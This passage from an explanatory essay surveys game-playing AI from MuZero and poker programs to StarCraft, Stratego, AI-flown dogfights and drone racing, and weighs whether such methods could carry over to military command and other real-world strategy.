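Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms at Berkeley, said that all these results came from settings that people can simulate perfectly, whereas a simulated arm misses the details of touching a surface, so a robot has to practise screwing on a bottle cap with real bottles. A finance minister's decisions must be even harder to simulate. François Chollet of Google said that humans are not very good at games. This is a reason not to treat a win over a Go champion as a measure of general strategic ability, since people may be much closer to the best possible performance in activities they evolved to do, such as forming alliances.

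On the other side, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI expected engineers to turn more and more problems into games as computing power grew. He also saw value in self-play beyond board games, because an equally matched opponent immediately exploits whatever you discover and so forces you to keep improving. He has been right about many problems, but only ones that somebody could turn into games. In Scientific American's *“Superhuman” AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games*, the AlphaZero engineer Julian Schrittwieser hoped to use the method to design drugs and help mathematicians find proofs, problems that, like AlphaFold's work on proteins, involve no opponent.

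### MuZero learns its own rules

DeepMind's next program was a direct attempt to remove the simulator from the search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, began from the observation that nobody has a perfect simulator for most real problems. Their program, MuZero, has three parts, which it learns together:

s₀ = h(observations)
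(r, s_k) = g(s_{k−1}, a_k)
(p, v) = f(s_k)

The function h turns what the program observes, such as a board or a screen, into a list of numbers s₀. The function g takes a list and a possible action a_k, and predicts the immediate reward r and the next list, s_k. Then f predicts move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. The search moves down the tree by applying g repeatedly, whereas AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game.

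The lists of numbers don't have to resemble a board. In training, the program takes a stretch of a real game and runs the same actions through g for five steps. It then compares its predicted rewards with the rewards it received, its predicted values with the results that followed, and its move probabilities with the search's choices. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect those predictions. A useful model of a trade dispute could also leave out most of what happens in both countries.

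MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a record across 57 Atari video games, which AlphaZero could not have played. These results refute the strong form of the simulator objection, the claim that superhuman planning requires someone to write the rules into the planner.

MuZero still needed the real game to practise in. It could start a new game at any time, it was given the legal actions at the current move, and it received every reward correctly. In its model, the same action in the same situation always had the same effect, and the method didn't address games of hidden information such as poker. It also needed a great deal of practice. The Atari record took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. Another version, which went back over its old games with its newest network, used 200 million frames,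 or about 39 days, and reached a median score of 731 on a scale where a human tester scores 100. Reusing experience can evidently greatly reduce the amount of new play needed, at least while the game stays the same.

MuZero's learned model has a weakness that matters more for conflict than for Atari. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained dozens of MuZero agents on three simple tasks (balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and the Atari game Breakout) and compared the model's predictions with what happened. The predictions got worse as the policy under evaluation moved away from the one that had gathered the data. MuZero's search limits the problem by favouring moves that the network already considers likely, where the model is more accurate. The model is therefore least reliable for plans unlike anything the program has tried, which are the plans a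 strategist needs to evaluate to surprise an enemy. Three simple tasks are a narrow basis, but the reason for the result is general, since a model learned from experience is a poor guide to situations outside that experience.

### What any learner needs

People learn to be better than others at war and business without closed rules, a fixed objective or simulations that take little compute. The objection can therefore only be that AlphaZero's way of learning such skill is unavailable, not that the skill can't be learned. The three conditions differ in whether AlphaZero's method needs them.

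The need for closed rules comes mainly from the method. A learner has to know some of the actions available to it, but it doesn't need a complete list. MuZero is given the legal moves only for its current position. When it searches further ahead, its network could consider illegal moves, but it quickly learns to ignore them because they never occur in its games. This is harmless in chess, but in war an action that has never occurred before may be legal, possible and decisive. A planner that has learned to ignore such an action may fail to anticipate it.

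The method also requires an exact simulator that can be restarted at will, as MuZero partly shows. Any planner needs some way to predict consequences, but people make do with rough predictions. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that there is a huge difference between a perfect model and a learned estimate of a complex reality. He was right, but a human opponent also works from an estimate, so a machine would only need a better estimate than its opponent's to win a real conflict.

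Every learning system needs some signal of how well it is doing, though the signal can be rough and can change. AlphaZero also needs its opponent's objective to be specified. This is simple in chess because one side's win (+1) is the other's loss (−1), so a single network can play both sides. Silver and colleagues say that their approach applies most directly to zero-sum games in which nothing is hidden. In a trade dispute, a government can write down its own aims but has to guess the other government's, and both may prefer some outcomes to a fight. If the guess is wrong, a program that trains against copies of itself will become very good at handling a dispute that differs from the real one.

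Learning from results alone takes many trials, for humans and machines alike. AlphaGo Zero's trainers replaced their best network only when a new one won more than 55% of 400 games against it, so as not to mistake luck for improvement. A new network of equal strength would pass that test only about 2% of the time. If the test were ten games long, it would pass about 38% of the time. Winning six campaigns out of ten is therefore weak evidence of a general's skill, and a machine learning only from the results of those ten campaigns would have the same difficulty telling skill from luck.

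Human strategists get round this by using what they have learned from reading history, arguing with colleagues and dealing with other people since childhood. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* makes a similar point about Go, where a human player can adapt at once to a hexagonal board or to a rule that the first capture wins. AlphaGo Zero started with random parameters, so it had no such knowledge to draw on. We therefore can't infer from its record how well a machine would do in a real conflict if it began with much of what people have written about war, trade and each other.

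## 2017–2026: hidden information, many players and real time

Both players in chess and Go can see the whole board. John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, thought real conflict was different. "Real life consists of bluffing", he said. *DeepStack*, the 2017 paper on an early poker program, quotes this remark in its case for poker. From 2017, researchers built strong programs for games that lack several of the conveniences Karpathy had listed in Go. In poker, the cards are dealt at random and players can't see their opponents' hands. In the six-player form, each player also faces five opponents instead of one. Dota 2 and StarCraft II have no turns, so a player who stops to think falls behind.

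### A bluffing game with a guarantee

A tiny version of poker shows how a player can be safe against an opponent she knows nothing about. Ann and Bob each put one chip in the pot. Ann's card is an ace or a queen, with equal probability, and Bob always has a king. Ann can show her card at once, in which case the higher card takes the pot, or she can bet one more chip. If she bets, Bob can fold and lose his chip, or he can call by matching her bet, and then the higher card wins. Ann should clearly bet with an ace. Her average winnings per hand depend on what she does with a queen:

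| | Bob always calls | Bob always folds |
|---|---|---|
| Ann always bluffs with a queen | 0 | +1 |
| Ann never bluffs | +½ | 0 |

If Ann always bluffs, Bob can call every bet, and she wins nothing on average. If she never bluffs, he can fold to every bet, with the same result. If she bluffs with one queen in three, she averages ⅓ × 0 + ⅔ × ½ = ⅓ of a chip when Bob always calls, and ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0 = ⅓ when he always folds. Bob can't lower that average by mixing calls and folds, even if she tells him her policy in advance. He can also hold her to ⅓ by calling two bets in three, because she then averages ⅓ whether she bluffs or not.

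This pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Ann has the better seat, but the advantage cancels out if the players swap seats after every hand. A player who uses the equilibrium policy in both seats then cannot lose on average, whoever the opponent is. This works because the game is zero-sum, so an opponent can only hurt her by winning her chips, and the equilibrium policy limits how many anyone can win. She will also profit from some mistakes without noticing them. For example, an opponent who never bets, even with an ace, wins nothing on average in Ann's seat and so loses a third of a chip every two hands.

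*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) notes that the superhuman programs for draughts, chess, Go and two-player poker all aimed for an equilibrium and did not try to exploit particular opponents. Nelson, in Wiener's account, exploited the particular opponents he faced.

### Libratus and Pluribus

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, of Carnegie Mellon University, built Libratus to play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players may bet as much as they have. AlphaZero's kind of search fails here because it gives each position a single value. For example, if Ann bluffs, she might win 1 chip if Bob folds and lose 2 if he calls. The more often she bluffs, the more often Bob should call, so the value of a bluff depends on how often she makes it.

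Libratus learned its basic policy through counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays a hand against itself, then calculates what each alternative to one player's decisions would have won or lost. If its policy was to fold, losing $100, and calling would have won $300, it adds $400 to its "regret" for not calling. In later hands it gives more probability to actions with more regret. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of its policies across hands approaches an equilibrium. The program can calculate the results of alternative actions because it has the policy of every player in the simulated game.

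The full game has about 10^161 decision points. Libratus therefore solved a simplified version, which treats similar hands and similar bets as the same, and worked out the finer details during play. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals, who shared a prize pool of $200,000. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes a part of the program that filled gaps in the simplified version, using the professionals' bets to decide which gaps mattered. Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds (compulsory opening bets) per 100 hands, according to The Gradient's *Libratus*.

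The guarantee does not hold with three or more players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each seller picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. On a clock face, three sellers at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock are in equilibrium, and so are three sellers at 1, 5 and 9. If one seller goes to 12 o'clock, expecting rivals at 4 and 8, and another goes to 1 o'clock, expecting rivals at 5 and 9, they end up almost side by side even though both followed an equilibrium policy.

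Shared interests cause the same problem even with only two players. Two governments may both prefer a common technical standard to incompatible ones. Agreement on either standard is an equilibrium, but if each government insists on its own, both are worse off.

Brown and Sandholm designed Pluribus, their program for six-player poker, to beat people in practice, without a theoretical guarantee. Its basic policy took eight days to compute on one server and cost about $144. During play it searched ahead, allowing for opponents who might switch to folding, calling or raising more often. One copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals and won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. A program with no edge would do at least that well about 3% of the time. In another 10,000 hands, with one professional against five copies, Pluribus won 3.2 big blinds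 per 100 hands. These results are good evidence that Pluribus was better than the professionals, though weaker evidence than Libratus's margin.

Six-player poker still leaves out much of what makes conflicts among several parties difficult. The rules forbid collusion, so Pluribus never faced a coalition. A later system, Cicero, did bargain over alliances.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game between two teams of five players, each controlling one hero. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy's base. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. A game lasts about 45 minutes. In that time, OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions per hero, while a game of Go has about 150 moves.

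OpenAI Five controlled each hero with a separate copy of the same neural network, which started from random play and improved by self-play. It used neither search nor human games. Most training games were against the current version, and about one in five was against an older one. Because a win comes only at the end of a long game, the designers added smaller rewards for things like gold, kills and damage to buildings. Over ten months the program played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota.

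In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost two games to strong human teams at The International, the main Dota 2 championship. After about eight times as much training, it beat the reigning champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days in an event called the Arena, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games.

OG played the program at a reduced version of Dota, which professionals rarely play and which the program had practised for the equivalent of thousands of years. Both sides could choose from only 17 of the 117 heroes, which removed most of the combinations that professional teams prepare. Hand-written scripts made some of the program's purchases. The program also received the state of the game as a list of thousands of numbers, including exact distances and health, which humans have to judge from the screen.

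*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits an earlier team with a program for one-on-one games. That program beat a leading professional, Danylo "Dendi" Ishutin, on stage in 2017, but other players soon found ways to beat it. Both sides receive computer-controlled soldiers, and one trick was to lure the program's soldiers into a long chase around the map while the player's remaining soldiers wore down its tower. The program had never encountered this trick, since no copy of it had abandoned normal play to try it, and it had no good response.

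### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II players must gather resources, build an economy and command an army at the same time, with most of the map hidden. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from nearly a million recorded games. In matches released in January 2019, early versions with up to 200 years of further practice each beat two professionals 5–0. One of the professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, then won a live rematch against a version that, unlike the earlier ones, had to move a camera to view the map. He repeatedly flew a few powerful units into the edge of AlphaStar's base and out again. Each time, AlphaStar's whole army turned back, so it never made the attack that would probably have won.

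Brown and Sandholm observed that people had learned with experience to beat both the Dota and the StarCraft programs. They suggested this happened because the training methods, unlike those for poker, were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Both games are zero-sum contests between two sides, so an unbeatable policy exists, but the programs hadn't found it.

Self-play can miss such a policy by cycling through the same strategies. Suppose an early attack beats a player who spends everything on growth, growth beats heavy defence, and heavy defence beats an early attack. A program that favours early attacks will learn to defend against copies of itself. Once its copies defend, it learns to grow, and once they grow, it learns to attack again. It improves against its latest opponent at every step but may end up no harder to beat. Training against older versions as well helps, but it cannot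 prepare the program for a tactic that none of them used.

DeepMind responded by training its agents in a league, which Oriol Vinyals and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) as a population of continually adapting strategies and counter-strategies. The main agents trained to beat every agent in the league. Main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, however odd or risky the method, so they didn't need to be good all-round players. Even a narrow trick was useful if it won most of its games, because the main agents then had to learn to stop it. League exploiters looked for weaknesses common to the whole population. The exploiters also periodically went back to imitating humans, which kept their later attacks varied.

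Sutskever had argued that an equally matched opponent immediately exploits whatever you discover. AlphaStar's league suggests that this is only partly true when the opponent is a copy, since a copy tends to share your blind spots. Some opponents have to be trained specifically to look for them, and the league's initial variety still came from a million human games. For war or trade, a planner would need to train against many simulated rivals, including some whose only job is to find its weaknesses. Governments already do this on a small scale with "red teams" of officials who play the enemy. But AlphaStar's exploiters could try only what StarCraft allows, so they could not discover threats outside the game's rules, such as a rival bringing in a third army.

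The final version of AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league in StarCraft II, with all three of the game's races, and ranked above 99.8% of players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls it the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport "without any game restrictions". It played on the ordinary game server, saw the game through a camera view, and was limited to 22 actions in any five seconds. Its rank shows great skill, but not that it could beat the best professionals.

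### Better plans or faster hands

A program can win a real-time game with an ordinary plan if it carries the plan out faster and more precisely than any human could. According to Nature Asia, some earlier StarCraft programs had relied on tens of thousands of actions per minute. In its January 2019 matches AlphaStar averaged about 280, fewer than Komincz, but it reached more than 1,000 for short periods during fights. Nearly every click also had a purpose, whereas humans often click out of habit. In one game AlphaStar attacked Komincz's army from three sides and won a battle that a human with the same plan would have lost, pulling individual units out just before they died.

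AlphaStar also used some better strategies. It built more workers than professionals thought worthwhile, so it could withstand losing some to raids. This needs no special speed, and humans could copy it. Because AlphaStar's actions were later capped, its Grandmaster result is better evidence of planning than its 5–0 wins, although its clicks were still unusually accurate.

OpenAI Five is harder to judge. OpenAI slowed the system's reactions to about a fifth of a second, close to a human's, but its five heroes coordinated almost perfectly, and it always predicted correctly whether an attack would kill. It also paid to revive dead heroes earlier than professionals usually did, to keep up the pressure. That was a strategic choice, but it may only work for a team that wins its fights so reliably.

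Poker is clearer evidence than real-time games of whether AI could out-strategise people. Pluribus took about 20 seconds per hand when playing against copies of itself, roughly half the time professionals take, but finishing a hand early wins no chips. Acting faster would matter in an attack on a computer network, but very little in a trade dispute.

### Stratego

In Stratego each player arranges 40 pieces with their ranks hidden from the opponent, who learns a piece's rank only when it fights. A player wins by capturing the opponent's flag. A player in Texas hold'em has to consider 1,326 possible hands, but a Stratego army has more than 10^33 possible arrangements, far too many for the methods that worked in poker.

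In 2022, DeepMind's program DeepNash won 42 of 50 Stratego games on the website Gravon and ranked among the site's top three players. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) announced that AI had mastered the game. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) included a comment from the former world champion Vincent de Boer, who expected DeepNash to do very well at the World Championship. At the 2023 championship, DeepNash won 19 of 28 demonstration games but lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

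Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, explain why the website had been an easy test. Most of the strong players had already left it. Those who remained did not know that they were playing a program or that its policy never changed, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly.

The program Ataraxos was described in a preprint in November 2025 and in *Nature* in September 2026. It played 163 million games against itself in a week on 16 graphics processors. The training run cost less than $8,000, while its developers estimated that training DeepNash cost $3 million or more.

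To choose a move, Ataraxos first uses a "belief network" to estimate what the opponent's hidden pieces are. The network learned to do this from self-play games, where the true ranks are known. The program then uses those estimates to sample many possible arrangements of the hidden pieces. For each candidate move, it plays on from these arrangements for up to 40 turns, using its own policy for both sides, and scores the resulting positions. Finally, it shifts its policy somewhat towards the moves with better average scores and picks a move at random according to the adjusted probabilities.

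Keeping the adjusted policy close to the original matters a great deal. Sokota and colleagues rated the program at 2,095 without search and 2,218 with it. When they removed the penalty that keeps the two policies close, the rating fell to 1,733, far below the rating without search. The program had fitted its plans to the quirks of its simulated opponent, a copy of itself, and the plans failed against anyone else. The result concerns one game, but any strategist who looks far ahead has to guess how others will respond and could make the same mistake.

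Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and arguably the best Stratego player ever, played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that it would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games, and received $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. The match was a much harder test than DeepNash faced. Visitors to the 2025 World Championship then lost 38 of 40 games to Ataraxos. Players found its pieces hard to identify, and it tried some bluffs that humans consider far too risky. It averaged little more than a second per move. Niemeijer had three free seconds per move plus a 15-minute reserve, so time pressure is unlikely to explain the score.

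### The claim for real decisions

Sokota and colleagues conclude that their results put "practical AI within reach" for many strategic problems, provided that "fast, accurate simulators can be constructed" for them. MIT's announcement, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026), is less careful. It suggests that the system could help with military manoeuvres, business negotiations and cybersecurity, but does not mention the need for a simulator near those examples. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* had earlier reported that Sandholm's companies might offer the technique behind Pluribus to business and military clients.

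The evidence for the claim consists of games. Besides Stratego, Sokota and colleagues applied the method to Barrage, a Stratego variant with eight pieces a side, where it beat three of the top four players. They also set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and in *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. In both card games they compared it with other programs, and its partners were copies of itself, so it avoided the lemonade sellers' problem of coordinating with somebody who has worked out a different plan. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) presented a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, a relative of the Kriegspiel that Shannon mentioned in 1950. Hidden information by itself is therefore no longer the serious obstacle it seemed in 2017. Programs have also coped with chance, long games, simultaneous action and, in poker at least, several opponents.

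The three conditions have changed much less, though the requirement for closed rules has loosened slightly. When an opponent made a bet that Libratus's simplified game did not include, the program solved the rest of the hand again with that bet added. Dota's publisher changed the game several times during training, and OpenAI's engineers used what they called "surgery" to carry the trained network over to each new version. But Libratus always had exact rules for what an unexpected bet did, and OpenAI Five could practise under the new rules as soon as they came out. An AI responding to an unexpected embargo would not have exact rules for its effects and could not practise under the new conditions in the same way.

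All of these programs relied on a fixed objective. OpenAI added rewards for gold and kills, which made learning easier, but the designers could choose those rewards sensibly only because everyone agrees on what wins a game of Dota.

Simulation now costs far less, but it is still just as necessary. Someone who played ten games of Stratego a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, and Ataraxos needed almost 900 times as many. Its belief network also depended on games that reveal the identity of every hidden piece. Real rivals often keep their secrets after a dispute ends, so a government may never learn whether its guess about the other side's intentions was right.

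Cybersecurity probably comes closest to meeting the condition Sokota and colleagues set, because defenders can copy a network, attack the copy and restore it afterwards. A simulator of a military campaign can also run fast enough, but its builders have to decide how the enemy's commanders will behave. If they get this wrong, a powerful search could make the army's plans worse, just as it lowered Ataraxos's rating.

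## 2019–2026: from simulators to aircraft and military command

A single aircraft is much easier to simulate than a military campaign because its flight depends mostly on physics. Since 2019, several teams have trained programs in flight simulators and then used them to fly real aircraft, and in drone racing such programs have beaten human champions. Military writers disagree about whether programs could have similar success in military command.

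### A dogfight with perfect information

In 2019 the US military's research agency, DARPA, hired eight teams to train programs for dogfights, close-range fights between fighter jets. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* the simulator their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built for the contest. The simulator ran much faster than real time, and the contest's fixed rules were easy to turn into a reward. The laboratory also supplied practice opponents, the best of which had learned by self-play.

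Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain the rules and the program they built for Lockheed Martin. No bullets fly. A jet does damage whenever its opponent is 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone in front of its nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second is

D = (3000 − d) / 2500

An opponent therefore takes 0.8 damage per second from 1,000 feet away and 0.2 from 2,500 feet away. A jet loses when its health reaches zero or it drops below an altitude of 1,000 feet. If neither jet has lost after 300 seconds, the fight is a draw.

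A beginner almost never lines up this shot by accident, so Pope and colleagues added smaller rewards for good positions, as OpenAI did for Dota. They adjusted these rewards after a former pilot and an Air Force officer watched the program fly. They trained one policy to seek a controlling position and two others to take shots, one cautiously and one aggressively. A fourth policy chose among these three ten times per second.

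Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin's program 16–4 in the final in August 2020. Its program then beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0. Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the course. Heron's program won mainly with very accurate shots as the two jets flew at each other head-on. Scharre (2023) points out in *AI's Inhuman Advantage* that pilots aren't allowed to take this shot in training, because the jets could collide. A collision in the simulation would kill nobody, so the program could take shots that would endanger a real pilot. But Scharre responds to complaints about unfairness by saying that war isn't fair, and an air force might accept the same risk with an uncrewed jet.

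A bigger problem is that the simulator gave each program its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. At 3,000 feet the two-degree cone is only about 105 feet across, so an error of 60 feet in the opponent's position could turn a hit into a miss. The 5–0 score is good evidence that programs can learn to manoeuvre and aim, but it isn't evidence of how they would do with a real radar.

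DARPA and the Air Force next put AI programs into a real jet, a modified F-16 called the X-62A, and flew it against F-16s with human pilots in 2023, as Kohler (2024) describes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. They began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to head-on passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Over 21 test flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but never needed to during the dogfights. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall later rode in the jet while it chased a crewed aircraft, as Copp (2024) reports in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*.

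Kohler's announcement gives no scores, so the flights are evidence that a learned policy can fly a real fighter safely, but not that it can beat a good pilot. Later tests have added some of the missing realism. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights in which the AI relied on data from an infrared sensor. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights between AI-enabled fighters as routine by September 2026, with combat beyond visual range still to come.

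### How a drone learned from a faulty simulator

Swift, a racing drone built by researchers in Zurich and at Intel, is the best-documented example of what engineers can do with a nearly accurate simulator. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained its policy in simulation, with rewards for approaching the next gate and for keeping that gate in the camera's view. A policy trained only in this way flies a real drone badly, because the real drone responds to commands slightly differently from the simulated one and its camera and motion sensors produce slightly wrong estimates of its position.

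The researchers measured both errors by flying the drone around the real track while an external system recorded its true position. They then added the errors to the simulator:

corrected prediction = simulator's prediction + error seen in similar situations

If, for example, the simulator predicts that the drone will drift 1.0 metre in a sharp turn, but it drifted 1.2 metres in the most similar recorded turns, the corrected simulator adds 0.2 metres. This works for the drone's movement because that error is nearly the same every time. Errors in the drone's estimate of its position vary from one pass to the next, so the corrected simulator draws them at random from a range that fits the recordings. The policy then trained further in the corrected simulator.

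Swift raced three human champions over three laps of a track with seven gates, after they had practised on it for a week. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. It lost four races by hitting its opponent, four by hitting a gate, and two by being slower. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for an expert pilot. But Swift did not take its opponent into account. It flew at full speed even with a comfortable lead, when a human would slow down to avoid a crash. The races therefore tested flying and hardly tested strategy. A change in lighting could also disrupt Swift, and it had not been trained to keep flying after a crash.

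Later drones needed less preparation at the track. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone that was competitive with a champion in an arena where its developers had no equipment to record its exact position. *MonoRace* (2026) describes the drone that won a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 using a single camera. The organisers designed the track and supplied the drone, so the team had to adapt its software to unfamiliar equipment, according to 张 (2026) in *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*. The drone beat three former human world champions, as DeGeurin (2026) reports in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*. Autonomous racing cars haven't reached this point. Kaufmann and colleagues say programs have outperformed humans in the racing video game Gran Turismo, but Maher (2026) reports in *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit* that real autonomous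 cars are still a few seconds slower than human drivers.

Like games, dogfights and drone races have a fixed objective. A racer has to pass the gates in order and finish first, and a dogfighter has to reduce the other jet's health to zero. But they did not require an exact simulator. An approximate one, corrected with a small amount of real data, was enough to beat world champions. The objection that AI succeeds only at tasks that are easy to simulate is therefore much weaker than it looked in 2018.

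However, the correction works only if the error stays the same. Air, like the rest of nature in Wiener's account, does not adapt to frustrate anyone. But an enemy who has always responded a day late can respond immediately next time, and the correction then makes the planner's predictions worse.

### Friction and fog

DARPA is now modifying standard F-16s so that a pilot can hand control to an AI by flipping a switch. The programme's manager, James Valpiani, said in DARPA's announcement (2026) that "many hard questions remain" about combat AI in the "fog and friction" of modern war.

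The phrase goes back to Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*. Friction is the build-up of small mishaps that makes a simple plan hard to carry out. An order arrives late, a bridge is too weak, or a tired battalion takes the wrong road. If a plan needs twenty things to happen on time and each has a 95% chance, there is only a 36% chance that they all will. Fog is uncertainty about where the enemy is, what he intends and, often, what one's own troops are doing.

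A planner trained in a simulator without friction would make plans with no slack. But friction affects human planners too, and engineers can build a lot of it into a simulator by making orders arrive late and trucks break down, much as Swift's corrected simulator gave it wrong positions. Pope and colleagues proposed adding random variation and incomplete information to the dogfight simulator for the same reason.

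Clausewitz's harder point is that in war the will is "directed at an animate object that reacts", meaning the enemy. James Johnson quotes him in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022). The OODA loop comes from the American strategist John Boyd, who described combat as a cycle in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. In a dogfight, a program gains a lot by completing this cycle faster than a pilot. Johnson thinks that orientation, or using experience and culture to make sense of what one sees, matters most in command, and that machines cannot do it. If he is right, a fast machine would just reach the wrong conclusion sooner. That leaves the question of why a machine couldn't make sense of a new situation.

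### Guessing what is over the hill

Hunter and Bowen, two scholars at the University of Leicester, base their answer in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2023) on the distinction between induction and abduction. Induction goes from past cases to the next one. For example, Germany attacked France across the Belgian plain in 1914, so it will probably do so again. Abduction starts with something puzzling and looks for the best explanation. Commanders need it to work out what the enemy is doing, and the Duke of Wellington described the whole business of war as "guessing what was at the other side of the hill". In May 1940, French airmen reported long German columns in the Ardennes, the hilly forest south of the Belgian plain, and the French had to work out whether these were a feint, a guard for the army's flank, or the main attack.

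Hunter and Bowen argue that war requires abductive reasoning, while machine learning relies on induction. Since neither can replace the other, they conclude that more data and computing power will not fix AI's limited usefulness in command.

This is a strong argument against using something like AlphaGo Zero as a general, because AlphaGo Zero can't represent any explanation that isn't a position on a Go board. It is a weaker argument about all machine learning, because how a system learned doesn't determine what it can do afterwards. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from past games, as human commanders learn from past cases, but its search found good moves in positions that had never occurred before.

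Part of abduction is calculation. Suppose the French staff had thought there was one chance in ten that the main attack would come through the Ardennes, and that columns as long as those reported were nine times as likely to appear with a main attack there as without one. Multiplying the earlier odds of 1 to 9 by nine gives even odds, so the staff should have started moving reserves. A program can easily do this calculation if someone supplies the numbers. Thinking of the right explanation and judging how well the evidence fits it are harder.

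General language models can at least attempt that part. In a note, Hunter and Bowen contrast "narrow" AI with general AI, which they say exists only in science fiction. Their journal received the paper on 3 November 2022, about four weeks before the release of ChatGPT. A language model is narrow in the sense that its basic training consists of predicting the next piece of text, but when asked to explain columns in a forest, it can produce a dozen explanations, including some that the questioner hadn't considered. It would take experiments to find out whether it ranks them as well as a good intelligence officer does. Armies have started trying such models as planning aids. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines one of them, the experimental system COA-GPT.

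Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, extend the abduction argument to language models. They cite a 2025 US Army exercise about a Chinese cyber-attack in which neither the students nor the model, GPT-4o, mentioned Taiwan. They admit that their evidence is anecdotal, and this example doesn't really support their argument. The model's omission was unhelpful, but the students, who can reason abductively, missed Taiwan too. A great deal of published writing also connects China's military plans with Taiwan, so a system that was good at induction should have mentioned it.

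The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a simpler case in *Could GPT-5 revolutionize military strategy?*, written in the days of GPT-4. He mocked GPT-4 for making illegal chess moves and put its play at about the level of the top programs of 1976. That evidence is now out of date. His other point, that wars change constantly and "cannot be perfectly simulated", is still true, but Swift beat human pilots after training in an imperfect simulator. Nobody knows how good a simulation of war has to be to give one side an edge.

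### The case for inhuman command

Scharre, who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the best military case for taking games seriously. In StarCraft II and Dota 2, the AI has the same units as its opponent and can see no more of the map than the rules allow. He argues that its wins must therefore come from command and control, meaning how it processes information and directs its forces. He expects AI to have the same advantages in combat, such as precision, coordination, attention to the whole battlefield at once, and a willingness to take worthwhile risks. However, he doesn't expect the same algorithms to work there.

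Some of his examples look like advantages in command, not just speed. Human Dota teams tend to divide the map among their players and keep to that division, but OpenAI Five moved its heroes around more often as the game developed. It also attacked with badly wounded heroes when the odds were good, whereas people usually retreat. According to Scharre, programs switch between boldness and caution as the situation requires, and don't seem to be bolder or more cautious than people overall. The same ability would make a general dangerous to an opponent.

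Scharre also describes how brittle these programs are. OpenAI once let an audience choose its program's heroes, and the audience, deliberately or not, chose a bad team. The program stuck to its familiar tactics, which didn't suit the new heroes, and performed poorly. The AlphaDogfight programs may have had the same weakness. Hunter and Bowen cite Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who say that AlphaDogfight's AI had become so used to complex opponents that a simpler threat fooled it. In a war, the enemy would be looking for such weaknesses.

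The games support the claim that a program may command forces in ways that people cannot match if it has practised under conditions close enough to the real ones, but may do worse than a competent officer if the conditions change. Drone warfare is closer to the first case, and an unexpected change of government is closer to the second.

Hill, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Blair, an Army officer, are more optimistic in *Alien Oracles* (2025). They expect advanced AI to produce brilliant plans that commanders cannot understand. Their evidence is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake, and AlphaStar's strange play. They compare such plans to Ulysses S. Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg. Grant left his supply lines, marched deep into enemy territory and captured the city, although his subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman had expected disaster.

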